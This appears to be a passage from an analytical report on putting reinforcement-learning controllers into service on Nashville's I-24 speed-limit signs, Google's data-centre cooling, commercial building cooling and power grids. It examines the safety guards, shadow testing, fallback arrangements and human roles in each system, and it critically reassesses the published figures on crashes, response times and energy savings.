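The training assumption that only 5 per cent of drivers would comply was cautious, because a policy that works when almost everybody ignores it does not depend on drivers' cooperation. Actual compliance can be higher, since a driver who obeys also slows the cars behind. Zhang and colleagues then tested the policy with 34 agents on a model of the whole westbound road, with several bottlenecks and different compliance rates. All the agents share one network, so the policy could move from eight simulated signs to 67 real ones without retraining.

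From January 2024 until the launch, the policy ran in shadow on live sensor data. Daniel Work, one of the researchers, said staff watching an early version approved of its decisions for the first five minutes and then changed their minds. "It failed in the first 10 minutes", he said, according to Government Technology's *Study Uses AI to Set Speed Limits on Tennessee Freeway*. The team adjusted the algorithm and retested it until it behaved satisfactorily. The road has about three unexpected jams a day, so the shadow period probably included around 200.

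Shadow running continued after the launch. Each new version of the software runs on live data at Vanderbilt University for about a month, then has to pass a checklist while connected to the traffic centre's software. By December 2024, 16 releases had gone through this process. Drawing on the same project, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) recommends that engineers wait until the sensors produce reliable data before they start building the model.

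The signs went straight to automatic control, without an advice stage. Each of the 67 signs needed a decision every 30 seconds, so staff would have had to approve 134 speed limits a minute. Gigax reports in *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* that the system made 70 million decisions in its first year, affecting 55 million trips.

### What the guards do and what staff decide

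Four fixed rules constrain the agents. The software applies them in this order:

1. **Step limit.** Before an agent chooses, the software removes every limit more than 10 mph above the one at the next sign ahead. If that sign shows 30, the agent can pick only 30 or 40.
2. **Speed matching.** If the agent picks 30, the software replaces it with the measured speed of traffic, rounded up to the next multiple of 10. Traffic moving at 47 mph would get a limit of 50, provided the step limit allows it. The software does the same when an agent picks 70 on a crowded road.
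3. **Legal maximum.** The software lowers any choice above the maximum for that stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places.
4. **No single bounce.** One sign may not show a higher limit than both its neighbours. A driver who passed 30, 60 and 50 would speed up for half a mile and then have to slow down. The software lowers the 60 to 50, the higher of the two neighbouring limits. An earlier description by Zhang and colleagues used the lower one, which would be 30.

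The traffic centre's software then checks the limits again before it posts them.

Traffic staff still record incidents and lower the maximum speed limit during roadworks, but they do not approve each limit the software sets. The software has less control over other equipment. For example, it only recommends changes to traffic-signal timing, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026).

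### How often the agents' choices stand

The figure that people usually quote for this system is 98 per cent, the share of decisions that reach the road without a correction. It leaves out the signs with lower legal maximums. Zhang and colleagues also give the figures that include them, and separate figures for rush hour:

| Decisions the guards left unchanged | All signs, whole day | All signs, rush hour | Without the lower-maximum signs, whole day | Without them, rush hour |
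|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 81.3% | 78.4% | 98.4% | 93.0% |
| Eastbound | 87.4% | 84.4% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Leaving out those signs is reasonable for judging the policy where its training assumptions hold. But the daily average also includes the nights, when 70 mph is nearly always right and there is little to correct. In the eastbound rush hour, when the signs matter most, the guards changed about one decision in seven even with the lower-maximum signs excluded. Most of these changes came from speed matching.

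The step limit acts before the agent chooses, so it isn't counted as a correction in these figures. The figures therefore overstate how often the network would have followed the rules by itself. Across all signs, the guards changed roughly 5 million of the 34 million decisions in the first six months, mostly by lowering a sign's limit to the legal maximum.

### Whether the agents react faster

The agents responded to a jam in under a minute on average, compared with over nine minutes in the traffic centre's records. The U.S. Department of Transportation presents this as a 90 per cent reduction in warning time, but the two times measure different things. The agents' time ends when a sign changes, while the centre's ends only after somebody has noticed the problem and entered it. The agents also don't have to know whether the cause is a crash, a breakdown or debris in the road.

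The researchers also used the agents' own radar data to determine when each jam started, so the agents' times exclude any delay before slow traffic reached a sensor. The old fixed rules make a fairer comparison because they used radar too. They took 2.15 minutes on average, and the agents were more than a minute faster.

The measured reliability of the warnings depended on which sensor was used to check them. For 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, Zhang and colleagues calculated how a typical car would have moved along four miles of the road. If the car dropped below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30. The agents gave this warning 98 per cent of the time according to the radar, but 88.6 per cent of the time according to cameras that track individual vehicles.

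The old rules ran in shadow mode on the same mornings and would have given the warning 74.4 per cent of the time, with about as many false alarms as the agents. This comparison is the best evidence that the agents improved on the rules, because both received the same traffic data.

The researchers also tried giving the system wider authority by letting it set a separate limit for each lane. With camera data as input, this raised correct warnings from 94.0 to 96.1 per cent but doubled false ones from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent. The road's operating rules require the same limit in every lane, and such a small gain is a weak reason to change them.

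### Whether the signs prevent crashes

Zhang and colleagues' summary reports a preliminary 26 per cent reduction in the crash rate. Their results section gives different figures, comparing the year before the signs with the year after:

| Crashes a month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| While the signs were, or would have been, active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| While they were inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
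| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes (those that follow an earlier one) | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The larger figure probably comes from the 26-percentage-point difference between the first two changes. The U.S. Department of Transportation leads its 2026 evaluation with the 14 per cent figure, but the evaluation uses the same monthly counts, so it does not provide a second estimate.

The 14 per cent depends on how the researchers sorted the crashes. A sign counts as active when it shows less than the maximum. The signs did not exist in the first year, so the researchers ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when they would have been active. For the second year, they used the signs' logs. If the first method labelled slightly more crashes as active, both changes could appear even if the signs had no effect on safety. Moving 2.6 crashes a month from the first row to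 the second would turn 18.4 and 23.6 into 15.8 and 26.2, almost exactly the later figures.

That is only a possibility, but the old radar data had known problems. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, judged the data too limited to represent traffic before the signs and took speeds from another source.

Chance could also explain the fall, which amounts to about 31 fewer crashes out of 221 over a year. Random variation alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. The drop in secondary crashes is too big for chance to explain. However, neither result isolates the agents' effect, because the signs followed the old rules for about 70 per cent of the second year.

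The official evaluation also compares two and a half years before the signs with a year and a half after. Primary crashes fell by 7 per cent, from 1,811 to 1,679 a year, although traffic grew. But the wider project also included longer ramps, emergency pull-offs and better traffic signals, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects from those of the signs.

Gu and Han used a stronger design. They estimated how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the signs, using three other stretches of highway around Nashville as a comparison group. Rear-end crashes were 14 per cent below the estimate. Adding up all their severity categories gives 2,330 crashes, 6 per cent fewer than the expected 2,479.

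Some of Gu and Han's other figures are inconsistent. They report an 18.1 per cent fall in crashes with suspected serious injuries, but their table lists 34 such crashes against an expected 29, which would be a rise. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (2026) repeats the 18.1 per cent figure, but as the fall in all crashes. For secondary crashes, Gu and Han's summary gives a fall of 13.8 per cent, but their counts (213 before and 174 after) give 18.3 per cent.

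A fall of around 6 per cent in all crashes, with a larger fall in secondary crashes, fits this evidence better than a fall of 14 or 26 per cent. Even this estimate is uncertain, because another of Gu and Han's tables shows slightly more crashes after the signs were introduced than before, and they warn that nobody has fully reconciled the state's crash databases.

The signs may also have made journeys slower. Gu and Han found that rush-hour congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. They think cautious settings are probably the cause. Growing traffic may explain part of the change. They estimate that the whole project returns $1.13 for every dollar spent, while the official evaluation puts the return on the AI system at $4.98. The estimates differ partly because the official evaluation counts reduced delay as a benefit, whereas Gu and Han found that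 delay increased.

### Whether drivers keep obeying

A lower speed limit can prevent a crash only if drivers slow down. Gu and Han found that compliance was lowest in the fast lane and highest in the slow lane. Morning commuters heading into Nashville complied less than people driving the other way in the afternoon. Measured compliance probably overstates the signs' effect, because a car in a jam cannot speed, and speed matching often sets the limit just above the speed of traffic.

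Gu and Han warn that the benefits will probably shrink if commuters get used to ignoring signs that nobody enforces, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploy system-wide data integration and conduct a data quality assessment* (2026) repeats the warning. Gu and Han recommend targeted policing or automatic enforcement during congestion.

The agents' own statistics would not show such a decline. The agents could react as quickly, warn as accurately and need as few corrections as before while drivers paid less and less attention. The road agency therefore needs to measure how much drivers slow down after passing a lowered limit, before the traffic ahead forces them to.

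### Google's cooling systems

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that advised staff on settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Staff checked each recommendation and carried it out. Google reported cutting cooling energy by up to 40 per cent, a figure that the industry still uses as a benchmark, according to the Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026).

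The operators prompted the move to automatic control. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found that carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. So they asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work.

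By 2018, the system controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the effects of possible settings, and the software chose those with the lowest predicted energy use that also met the safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- **Before an action:** the software discards options it has low confidence in. It checks the rest against the operators' constraints, and the data centre's local controller checks them again.
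- **While the system runs:** it monitors the constraints continuously and keeps in constant contact with the equipment.
- **If something goes wrong:** control passes automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes. The old rules stand by as a backup, and operators can override the system or leave AI control at any time.

Google also limited the system to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety. Savings grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. These savings are relative to the data centres' own past performance, so other changes at the sites may have contributed.

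It is debatable whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as such without firmer public evidence, because ordinary predictive control also chooses settings from predictions. The later commercial system used a similar method, and its developers call it reinforcement learning.

### The commercial cooling trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes trials at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked with Trane, which supplies building controls. Every five minutes, the agent chose up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running. It had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the resulting readings.

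The agent could obey the first group with certainty but had to predict whether an action would break the second. It used ten neural networks and treated disagreement between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F, and the networks predict 44.6°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.6°F. The agent rejects the action because the sum of the two, 45.2°F, is above the limit.

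The team had no accurate simulator, and old records were a poor substitute. The existing rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a network trained on their records learned to predict energy use from the conditions and ignored the settings. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote tests based on engineering knowledge. One test checked that the network predicted lower energy use when one chiller (a machine that cools water) replaced two on a day with little demand. They decided whether a new model could go live mainly by its combined score on these tests. They also trained the agent on data from its own period in control, although there was about ten times as much data from the rules.

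Control alternated daily between the agent and the old rules for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand, and left out the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects did not count towards the other's results. The agent saved about 9 per cent of the energy at the university and 13 per cent at the other building. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, so they might have been smaller in a midsummer trial. But engineers had improved the old rules before the trials, so savings at an ordinary site might be larger.

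This design is much stronger than comparing one year with the next, and it also tested switching back to the old system dozens of times. Nashville could alternate between its old rules and its agents in the same way. This would measure delay well, but crashes are too rare to compare quickly. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a 14 per cent difference from 18.4 crashes a month would require about 40 months under each algorithm, or more than six years in total.

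An operator had to flip a switch before the agent could control the building. Control returned to the old rules automatically if the agent broke a constraint by more than the permitted amount or could not find a valid action. Trane or the developers could also stop the agent whenever they were uncomfortable with its choices, and a Trane operator then had to switch it back on.

Setting the constraints took more work than anyone expected. Building managers could easily tell whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some constraints conflicted and left the agent with no permitted action. Others blocked actions that the old rule-based controller took routinely, and the team found these by comparing the two controllers' decisions.

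The *Survey* describes this work as two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The Uptime Institute reports that data centres increasingly use AI to manage cooling and often claim double-digit savings, but these figures are hard to compare and may not indicate what another site would save.

### A hundred cars on the same road

A trial in November 2022, also on Interstate 24, put learned controllers in 100 cars to smooth the traffic around them. Zhang and colleagues call it the largest field test of its kind. The controllers adjusted each car's speed through its cruise control, while a driver steered and could take over by braking. Each controller therefore had its own supervisor, who had to be in the car anyway. Because the road carries 160,000 vehicles a day, any effect of 100 cars on overall traffic is hard to separate from ordinary variation.

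### Why power grids are still in the simulator

Grid control rooms have reached the advice stage with conventional software such as GridOptions. Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning still comes from simulators, as in the competition that gave agents a limited budget for alarms.

Better control of power grids would be valuable. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) worked with grid operators to build *RL2Grid*, a benchmark of 39 tasks in which an agent must keep a simulated grid running for a month. Operators currently reconfigure substations by hand, based on what has worked before, because no existing method can find the best configuration for a large grid. Even a substation with four lines, two generators and one group of customers can be reconfigured in 55 ways, and some substations in the benchmark can be reconfigured in more than 65,000.

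One obstacle to automatic control is that some systems lack a good fallback. In Nashville and in the cooling trials, existing rules could take over at once. But if an agent that reconfigures substations cannot handle a situation, control passes to a person, who needs time to understand it.

Guards are also harder to build for a power grid, because a sign can always show a legal speed limit, while a grid action that looks safe can still lead to trouble later. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a guard that simulates each action before allowing it. In runs of up to 200 steps on a small grid, an agent lasted 164 steps on average without the guard and 188 with it. An agent taking random actions that passed a safety check lasted only 102. The guard helped, but it could not replace a competent policy or prevent every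 failure.

Shadow running produces evidence slowly because serious faults are rare. A grid with one serious fault every two weeks would provide only 26 cases in a year. Even if the agent handled all of them correctly, its true failure rate could be as high as 11 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Nashville's agents, by contrast, encountered that many unexpected traffic jams in little more than a week.

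Engineers also need a simulator to judge what the agent's unused decisions would have done. Marchesini and colleagues say that simulators must become more realistic before agents can be used in practice. For instance, engineers disagree about how often operators can switch equipment without wearing it out. Malik adds that a policy trained on one grid frequently fails on another, so success in one country would not show that the policy works in the next.

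These obstacles are smaller for advising on the next day's overloads and making small battery adjustments, so an agent could start with those tasks. The operator trials planned under AI4REALNET could provide evidence about the advice. Letting an agent reconfigure substations without approval should come much later.

### What people kept

| System | Who approves each action | Who sets the limits | Who handles exceptions | What happens when the agent stops |
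|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville signs | Nobody | Road authorities; staff can lower the maximum | Traffic staff | Fixed rules are available |
| Google's data centres, 2016 | Staff, who also carry it out | Staff | Staff | Staff carry on without its advice |
| Google's data centres, 2018 | Nobody | Operators | Operators, with automatic backup | The old rules take over |
| Commercial cooling trials | Nobody | Building managers, Trane and the developers | Trane and the developers | The old rules take over; an operator restarts the agent |
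| 100-car trial | Nobody | The developers | The driver | The driver takes over |
| Power grids, with advice | The operator | The grid company | The operator | The operator works without it |

In all the automatic systems, people stopped approving individual actions but still set limits and handled unusual cases. That work requires staff who understand both the equipment and the agent. A road agency that plans to save labour with such a system should first estimate the hours it will spend checking sensors, revising constraints and testing new versions.
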